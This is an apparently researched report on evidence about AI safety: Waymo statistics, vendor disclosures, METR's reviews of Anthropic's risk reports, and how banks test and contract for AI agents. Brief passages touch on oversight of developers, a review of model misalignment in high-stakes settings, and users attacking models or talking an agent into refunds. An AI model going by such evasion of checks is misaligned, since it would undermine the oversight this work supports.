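Waymo's record includes two deaths in 2025, both in crashes where other vehicles ran into its cars. One person died in San Francisco in January, and a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, in September. If those were the only deaths by June 2026, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. These crashes are weak evidence of how well Waymo's cars drive, but leaving them out would require a judgment about fault that the human figures don't include. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. With three serious-injury crashes, the upper bound is about 0.03 per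 million miles, one-seventh of the human rate.

California's 50,000 miles of testing at each stage is very little by comparison. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so a clean record hardly separates a good system from a mediocre one. Testing can reveal frequent faults, such as hard braking or getting stuck, but the rest of the argument that the system is safe has to come from the safety case. Evidence about deaths can come only from large-scale use after release, so the public bears some of the risk of collecting it. Widening access in stages limits how many people are exposed while there is still little data, provided the regulator reviews the results before each expansion.

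### Where the comparison with general-purpose AI fails

Driving is one task, and a mile in Phoenix is reasonably similar to the next, while a general-purpose model may write a wedding speech, a tax letter and a database query within an hour. A low average error rate could hide a high error rate in tax law, just as Waymo's record on city streets hid a problem on freeways. Developers also can't certify that a chatbot will work only within its intended uses, because customers keep finding new uses.

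There is also no agreed unit for measuring the use of AI assistants, as miles measure driving. Suppose an assistant gives seriously harmful advice 100 times in a month in which a million people have 20 million conversations and send 200 million messages. The rate is one in 10,000 users, one in 200,000 conversations or one in two million messages. If people start sending twice as many messages to get the same help, the rate per message halves although nobody is safer. There is no useful human benchmark either, because nobody records how often friends, search engines or professionals give equally bad advice.

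Harm from a conversation with a chatbot is harder to trace than a car crash. A crash has a time, a place and usually a police report, and the car's sensors record it. Someone who follows bad medical advice may fall ill weeks later and never mention the chatbot to a doctor. If a criminal uses a model to write part of an attack, the victim sees only the attack, and the developer may have no record connecting it to the model. People also attack AI models and share the methods that work, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use can change within a day.

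The comparison works better for a product with one job. An insurer that uses AI to settle claims can count wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, compare that rate with its staff's, and start with the simplest cases. It could also record near misses, as the DMV does, because a wrong payment that a clerk catches is as informative about the system as one that reaches the customer.

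## What vendors disclose about safety and who checks it

An insurer can count an AI system's wrong decisions only after it starts using the system. Before that, it depends mostly on documents the vendor supplies or pays for. These range from slogans to audits based on a developer's internal records, and it is much harder to mislead an insurer with some than with others.

### Five kinds of evidence

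The table starts with the kind that is easiest to make look good.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | The vendor | What the vendor is willing to promise | How often the product fails |
| System card | The developer | How a model did in named tests | What happened in tests the developer left out |
| Certificate | An outside auditor, within a scope the company chooses | That the company has certain procedures and follows them | How the model behaves |
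| Outside test | The tester, using whatever access the developer grants | That someone else found a particular ability or failure | How a later version behaves |
| Audit with internal data | The auditor, under terms agreed with the developer | Whether the developer's own records support its claims | Much that the public can verify, if the developer redacts the evidence |

A phrase such as "enterprise-grade safety" is hard to prove false because it doesn't refer to anything measurable. Lying in a system card is riskier because the card names tests, some of which outsiders can repeat, and many employees know the real results. California's SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

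Developers are more likely to report safety results selectively than to invent them. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. By chance, the new model will do better on about ten of them. If the developer publishes only those ten in its model card, the card will wrongly suggest that the new model is safer, even though every number in it is accurate.

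Admissions are usually the most believable part of a vendor's safety report, since a company has little reason to invent them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. He praised Anthropic on the condition that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

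A certificate ranks above a system card in the table because it requires an outsider's signature, but the system card is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a model will do.

### Reading a result in a system card

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models." Safety results like this depend heavily on the test conditions, so a buyer needs to ask about them.

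- **Which version?** Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1. Most customers buy Fable 5.1, which *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes as the same model with classifiers on top.
- **Which safeguards?** Results improved when Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, because the system prompt there contains safety instructions.
- **Which test?** The decline appeared in single messages. In longer conversations the model did about as well as Mythos 5.
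- **Who ran it?** Anthropic did, using its own standard set of safety tests.

The second question matters most to a company that builds its own product on Claude, because that product doesn't come with the claude.ai system prompt. Suppose a model responds badly to 3% of harmful requests on its own and to 1% with the system prompt from the developer's chat app. A company that reads only the 1% figure and writes no safety instructions should expect about three times as many bad responses as it planned for.

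Anthropic reported in its June card that its new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to improve the training of later models. A charity that built a helpline on the same model would have had to solve the problem itself.

The same questions apply to outside tests quoted in a system card. The Mythos 5.2 card, published on 9 November, includes a summary by METR (2026), which judged the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. But METR had made these observations by 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

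For the previous model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. This is useful work, but a buyer who sees "evaluated by METR" might assume that METR produced most of the evidence.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Business customers often ask for two documents that concern the company more than the model.

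SOC 2 is a report by an accounting firm on how a service provider protects its customers' data and systems. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

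For example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check whether staff closed their accounts on time. This matters to a bank because an open account could give a thief access to its prompts. But the auditor doesn't test the model, so the report wouldn't show whether the model gives dangerous medical advice.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organization manages AI. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. The organization chooses which activities the certificate covers and which controls to use, and gives reasons for leaving out any on the standard's list. An outside body then audits how the organization manages AI. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor normally returns each year.

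The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum resistance to jailbreaks. A company can follow its risk procedure correctly and still misjudge the risk. Anthropic's transparency page cites the certificate as an example of "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That is fair if it means an auditor confirmed that Anthropic has a system for managing risk, but the certificate does not show that the capability thresholds were right or that the classifiers worked. Anthropic held this certificate while the eleven-month gap went unnoticed.

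Both documents still help a buyer rule out careless vendors. A startup that can't show who has access to customer data probably doesn't control its model carefully either. The buyer should read the full SOC 2 report because it lists the products covered and any controls that failed, which the badge on a website doesn't show.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An evaluator with access to a developer's internal data can check whether the developer's public conclusions match what it knows privately. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, and its findings have not always been welcome.

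In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported this. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to about 17% of their colleagues could disagree (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review had at least some effect.

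The August report covered models up to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But the review found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", which Anthropic had not told the public.

That threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one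 of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty where it mattered. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but "not yet" still suggests far more confidence than the company had.

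In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic's statement in its November securities filing doesn't establish that the July models had crossed it, because the company based that statement on what it expected from future models.

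### What Anthropic redacted

METR's team had access to Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa, the team saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, received internal data on training, and could ask Anthropic's researchers what the numbers meant. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

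Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. In its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

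Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

That judgment was uncertain. Most of the team estimated that the pace had about doubled, but an increase to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for each training run.

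Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help a less careful developer. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which competes with those developers. Only someone who reads the redacted material can judge how much of it was dangerous and how much was merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the report was worth having even with the redactions, but also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

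### How independent the evaluators are

The terms of METR's work have varied widely within a few months. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| September test of Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's scores and answers, plus ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
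| October review on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| November review on automated research | The private report, internal metrics and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning that they hold no equity in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It also named as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, so buyers have reason to look closely at how it meets the independence requirement.

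Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

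The stronger objection is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and banks can't make them leave. METR once said, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

The evidence for bias is weaker. METR did the system card tests without pay, and this year it has twice published conclusions Anthropic would have preferred to avoid, the second time while the company was preparing to go public. Friendly evaluators might still give a company the benefit of the doubt in ways outsiders can't see. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

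### Two public indexes

Outsiders without special access can still compare what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover topics such as the training data, the model's risks and how people use it. A developer gets a point for each item it discloses.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says those two disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the index scored, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to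 avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, gave considerably higher scores to companies that sell mainly to businesses. They earned about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they built their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, which would be encouraging for buyers, but there were only four such companies.

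Part of the drop in the average came from changes to the index, which added new questions and several companies with low scores. The way the researchers collected information also differed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* reports that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic. A company that answers for itself can point to documents that an outsider might miss. The paper discloses that one of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring.

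The more basic limit is that the index measures disclosure, so a company that published a full account of a dangerous model could score higher than one that said little about a safe model. The scores also describe models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are well behind those on sale now.

The AI Safety Index is meant to grade safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collects public documents and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than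 people.

Grades like these depend on the panel's judgment, and another panel might weigh the six areas differently. The experts mostly see what companies choose to publish, so a company with good private practices and few documents would get low grades. The organizer also has a position on the question it asks the panel to grade. The December grades predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause, the kind of policy the panel examines.

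A buyer can use both indexes to find out what a vendor hasn't disclosed and then ask for it. Neither index is precise enough to help a buyer choose between two vendors with similar scores.

### When a safety claim is false

In the United States, general consumer law already applies to claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. State attorneys general have similar powers.

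Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024.

By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300,000 independently checked summaries without a severe error to support a rate of at most one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. If a wrong drug dose counts but a missing allergy doesn't, the rate can be very low while patients remain at risk.

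Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years, if it uses such figures in advertising, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or hire an independent auditor to support them. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. Hospitals probably benefit more from an explanation of the calculation than they would have from a fine.

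Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In its case against the company, the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, because the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. On 100 general texts, half of them written by AI, the tool would make 47 mistakes at the measured rate, compared with two at the advertised rate and about 50 from guessing.

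Workado had applied an accuracy result from one kind of text to every kind. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers and report to the agency. The order didn't include a fine, so the deterrent for a first offense is modest, although breaking an FTC order can lead to penalties.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

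The FTC hasn't accused either company of deceiving anyone, but its subpoenas can compel answers, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to share. Subpoenas are one of the few ways a developer could face legal consequences if its private records contradicted its public claims about safeguards. Such a case would still be harder than Workado's, because a claim that risk is "low" is much less testable than a claim of "98% accurate."

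### The dispute over whether Anthropic is safe

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

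Tegmark's signature on the statement is consistent with the C+ that his institute's panel gave Anthropic. A company can have the best safety practices in its industry and still take risks that many people consider unacceptable. In much of the argument over the statement, people confuse those two standards.

Anthropic still maintains that a pause by one careful company would leave the field to less careful ones. It points to its published risk reports, its outside evaluators and, since the end of November, a delay in its own work. It also argues that it can't publish information that would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators have to examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

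Some of the dispute is about facts. The critics say Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI, and METR's finding that AI is speeding up the company's research supports the substance of that claim. Outsiders could also test whether Anthropic's safeguards work by repeatedly attacking the products people use. This would provide better evidence than the company's own tests, particularly if the testers could publish without permission.

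The claim that rivals would soon take Anthropic's place is harder to check because an evaluator would need to compare unreleased models from several developers. No outside body has published such a comparison, and redactions like those in METR's assessment would prevent readers from making their own.

Evidence about Anthropic's future conduct would be most convincing if the company made commitments in advance. Before an evaluation begins, it could publish which results would lead it to delay a model and who outside the company would confirm that the delay had achieved its purpose. A six-week delay at a time Anthropic chose is weaker evidence than a delay it had promised and didn't want.

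Even complete access to Anthropic's records wouldn't settle how large a risk of catastrophe a private company should be allowed to impose on people who never agreed to it. Someone who thinks no such risk is acceptable will reject Anthropic's case no matter how well its safeguards work.

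## How customers test, contract for and validate AI systems

Before a bank lets a Claude model answer complaints, it needs to know how often the finished product will make serious mistakes with its own customers, which it can measure itself. It doesn't also have to decide whether Anthropic is a safe company. Suppose an American bank receives 40,000 complaints a year and wants to buy an AI agent that reads each complaint, looks up the account, writes a reply and refunds small fees.

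### Defining the job and asking for evidence

The bank starts by writing down what the agent may do, which data it may see and when a person must take over. It might allow refunds of up to $50 but send any complaint about fraud, discrimination or a death in the family to staff. Before testing the agent, it also defines what counts as a serious failure, such as rejecting a valid claim, revealing another customer's data or promising money the bank won't pay. Otherwise, staff who want the product may decide after the test that an embarrassing error wasn't serious.

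The bank also has to decide how many serious failures it will accept. At a rate of 0.5%, the agent would seriously mishandle 200 complaints a year. Reviewers can judge whether that is tolerable by applying the same definition of a serious failure to past replies by the bank's own staff. If staff seriously mishandle 1% of complaints, the agent would be an improvement, but if they mishandle only 0.1%, the agent would have five times as many serious failures.

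The bank probably can't blame the agent for those mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Next, the bank asks the vendor for evidence. A system card and a security certificate are worth reading, but neither covers complaints about overdraft fees. The bank should also ask what happens when a classifier blocks a request, how often other customers have found serious errors, and which model the agent runs on, since a vendor that doesn't know can't warn the bank when that model changes. Loeb's *AI Contracting* (2026), a law firm's account of discussions with in-house lawyers in July, reports that buyers too often meet vendors who can't explain basic facts about their own products.

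### Designing the acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the customer agrees to use it. The bank should draw the test cases at random from last year's complaints so that the mix matches its real work. It should keep the cases from the vendor where it can, since the vendor could otherwise tune the product to them.

The bank has to test the product its customers will use, with the same model version, instructions, tools, classifiers and fallback model. For instance, a customer who writes about a phishing message might trigger a cybersecurity classifier, and a weaker model would then answer. The bank would not discover this by testing only the stronger model.

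By the 3/n rule, the bank needs about 600 test cases with no serious failures to show with 95% confidence that the serious failure rate is at most 0.5%. One failure in 600 raises the upper bound to 0.79%, or 316 complaints a year, so the bank can no longer conclude that the agent meets the limit. The agent may still meet it, because the observed rate is only 0.17%.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of passing 600 cases without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects bad agents just as reliably and passes many more of the good ones.

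| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 950 | 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 1,260 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 5% | 93% |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it begins with 600 cases and adds 350 more after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that probability.

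A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of complaints come from people in serious financial difficulty, a sample of 600 will include about 12 of them. Even if the agent handles all 12 well, its failure rate with this group could be as high as 22%. The bank needs a separate test set of complaints from this group, and 300 cases without a failure would lower that upper limit to 1%.

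Running the same complaint several times measures consistency, but it adds less information about the failure rate than running new complaints. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same complaint, 200 complaints run three times each provide only about as much information about that rate as 300 complaints run once. The bank should therefore use each complaint once to estimate the failure rate, then run perhaps 50 of them five times to check consistency. Consistency matters because two customers with identical complaints could reasonably object to receiving different refunds, even if either refund would have been acceptable alone.

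Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch only 80% of serious failures, finding none in 600 cases supports an upper limit of about 0.6% on the serious failure rate, not 0.5%. The bank can measure the share they catch by planting replies with known errors among those they check.

### Trial, limits and review

An agent that did well on old complaints may do worse on live ones, partly because some customers will try to talk it into refunds. For the first few weeks, the bank could have the agent draft replies and let staff decide what to send. The bank could then let the agent reply directly to 5% of complaints, about 170 a month, with staff checking every reply soon afterwards.

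Limits on the agent's actions protect the bank from failures that testing missed. A $50 limit on each refund is not enough if someone finds a wording that always gets a refund, because 1,000 such requests would cost $50,000. A daily limit of $2,000 on all refunds would keep the loss to at most $2,000 a day.

The bank also needs a rule for pausing the agent. Suppose staff check 200 random replies a month after the trial, and the bank pauses the agent if they find four or more serious failures. An agent that fails at the 0.5% limit would trigger a pause about once every four and a half years. If its failure rate rose to 2%, each month's check would have a 57% chance of triggering a pause. Staff must be able to handle the complaints during a pause, as some users of Fable 5 found in June when it became unavailable overnight.

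The bank should repeat the acceptance test when the vendor replaces the model, and at least part of it when anyone changes the agent's instructions or tools. The bank can only do that in time if the vendor tells it about changes.

### The terms that matter in a contract

| Term | What the bank would ask for | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | A warning, and access to the new model while the old one still runs | Replies change before anyone has tested them |
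| Version pinning | One fixed version of the model for a stated period | The vendor moves the bank to a newer model automatically |
| Incident notice | News of a breach or serious fault within a set number of hours | The bank hears about it from its customers |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the live product and inspect its records | The bank has to take the vendor's word |
| Data handling | Limits on storage, training and human review, with deletion at the end | The vendor trains on customers' complaints |
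| Continuity | Access during a wind-down, and help with moving to another vendor | Complaints pile up while the bank looks for a replacement |
| Liability | A cap in line with likely losses | The bank pays for most of the damage |

Developers rarely promise customers that a model will stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares the terms of six model providers and finds no contract that guarantees this or guarantees notice of changes. Every contract lets the provider change or discontinue the service. Notice periods, such as Anthropic's 60 days before it retires a model, appear in technical documentation, which the provider can rewrite at any time.

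Four of the six providers offer pinned versions. Four also document aliases, general model names that redirect to newer models over time. A bank that connects its agent to an alias may therefore get a new model without doing anything. Even a pinned model can behave differently when the provider changes how it runs the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

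Sixty days' notice before a model is retired may be too short for a large customer. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire on 30 November. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, a test of 1,550 complaints takes about 260 hours. A team of four could finish in two weeks, but a monthslong trial of the replacement wouldn't fit within the notice period.

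*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack) compares AI vendors' contracts with those for ordinary online business software, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout.

| Term | AI vendors | Ordinary software vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Guarantees that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
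| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The largest differences are in data and documentation. Both matter to the bank because complaints contain private information and the documentation may be the only written account of what the agent does. But Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts in the sample. A bank with a large budget can also negotiate better terms than those in a vendor's standard contract.

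Vendors are more willing to share information than to accept responsibility for errors. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists audit rights and incident notice among the clauses becoming standard. It lists accuracy guarantees and liability for hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) as still in dispute. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness".

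A liability cap usually depends on what the customer pays. If the bank pays $200,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, a fault that costs 5,000 customers $100 each would leave the bank with at least $300,000 of the $500,000 loss. National Law Review suggests asking the vendor to cover claims over biased or inaccurate output and, if it refuses, using that refusal as leverage to make it commit to detecting errors or providing human review. For a complaints agent, that commitment could be more useful than the coverage, because detecting errors early also protects the customers.

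### What buyers check in practice

In a survey reported in Levelpath's *AI Cost Control*, 39% of buyers said they had added exit or transition clauses to AI agreements in the past year. Levelpath sells software to purchasing departments, so its respondents may be better organized than most buyers. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) says that customers often neglect these clauses until they want to change vendors.

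There is less evidence about testing. In the 2023 hospital survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local patients. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding to the use of outside vendors' models. None of these surveys asked whether buyers set a failure limit before testing, so they can't show how many buyers run a test that a bad product would probably fail.

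### How banks validate models

Banks have more practice at validating models than most buyers because their regulators have published guidance on models since long before chatbots. The regulators use "model" broadly, to mean a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A credit-scoring formula counts as a model even if it involves no AI.

The main US guidance, known as SR 11-7, dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers these practices:

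- Before first use, the bank normally validates a model by examining its design and comparing its output with real outcomes.
- People with the expertise, independence and influence to force changes examine the model critically, which regulators call "effective challenge".
- The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand their risks.
- After approval, staff monitor whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

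The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the product and have its own staff or an outside party validate it.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The complaints agent is therefore exempt, but the guidance may cover an older statistical program that sorts complaints by urgency. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

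The exemption matters less than it seems to, partly because the guidance isn't enforceable even for models within its scope. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices. The guidance's methods also suit the complaints agent. For example, the department that wants to buy the agent shouldn't grade the acceptance test. The bank can't examine the design of a Claude or GPT model, but it can give the same complaints to two vendors' agents and its own staff, then track how often customers reopen complaints the agent closed.

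On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. OCC (2026) advises that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. It notes that a simple program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the complaints agent needs much closer control once it can pay refunds.

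Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may ask. Examiners may look at whether a person approves each action beforehand ("human-in-the-loop") or watches with the power to intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). The bank's trial moves from the first arrangement to the second. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions, document requests and risk levels for AI examinations in September.

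By contrast, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't exempt generative AI from its principles on model risk, which have been in force since May 2024. The principles define models to include those with qualitative output, which can cover a written reply. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so many smaller banks fall outside them.

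The European Union goes further on contracts. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to include certain terms in contracts for technology services. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must set performance targets, require the vendor to report developments that could seriously affect the service, let the bank and its regulators inspect and audit the vendor, and provide for a transition period when the contract ends. An American bank has to bargain for most of these terms, while a European bank can tell the vendor that it isn't allowed to sign without them. The European bank may still have to decide whether handling complaints counts as a critical or important function.

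### The US government's terms

The US government is one of the few buyers large enough to set its own contract terms. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* reports that a White House memo, M-25-22, told federal agencies to include certain conditions in AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, responded with a standard clause for systems built on language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from GSA's existing rules, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

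Under the clause, a vendor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The vendor must report a material change that weakens safeguards, accuracy or performance within seven days of identifying it. The government can run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete government data, including any model weights it fine-tuned on that data, and document the deletion.

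*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas a June draft had allowed suspension until the vendor fixed performance problems. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that vendors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

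These terms are close to the ones missing from the six providers' contracts, which suggests that vendors can offer them when a customer is important enough. But "reasonable efforts" is weaker than a guarantee, and a change may already have affected users by the time a seven-day notice arrives. Zava also points out a gap for agencies that buy through an intermediary. If the underlying model's developer retires it, the intermediary only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide the successor. The bank would have the same problem with a small vendor whose agent runs on Claude.

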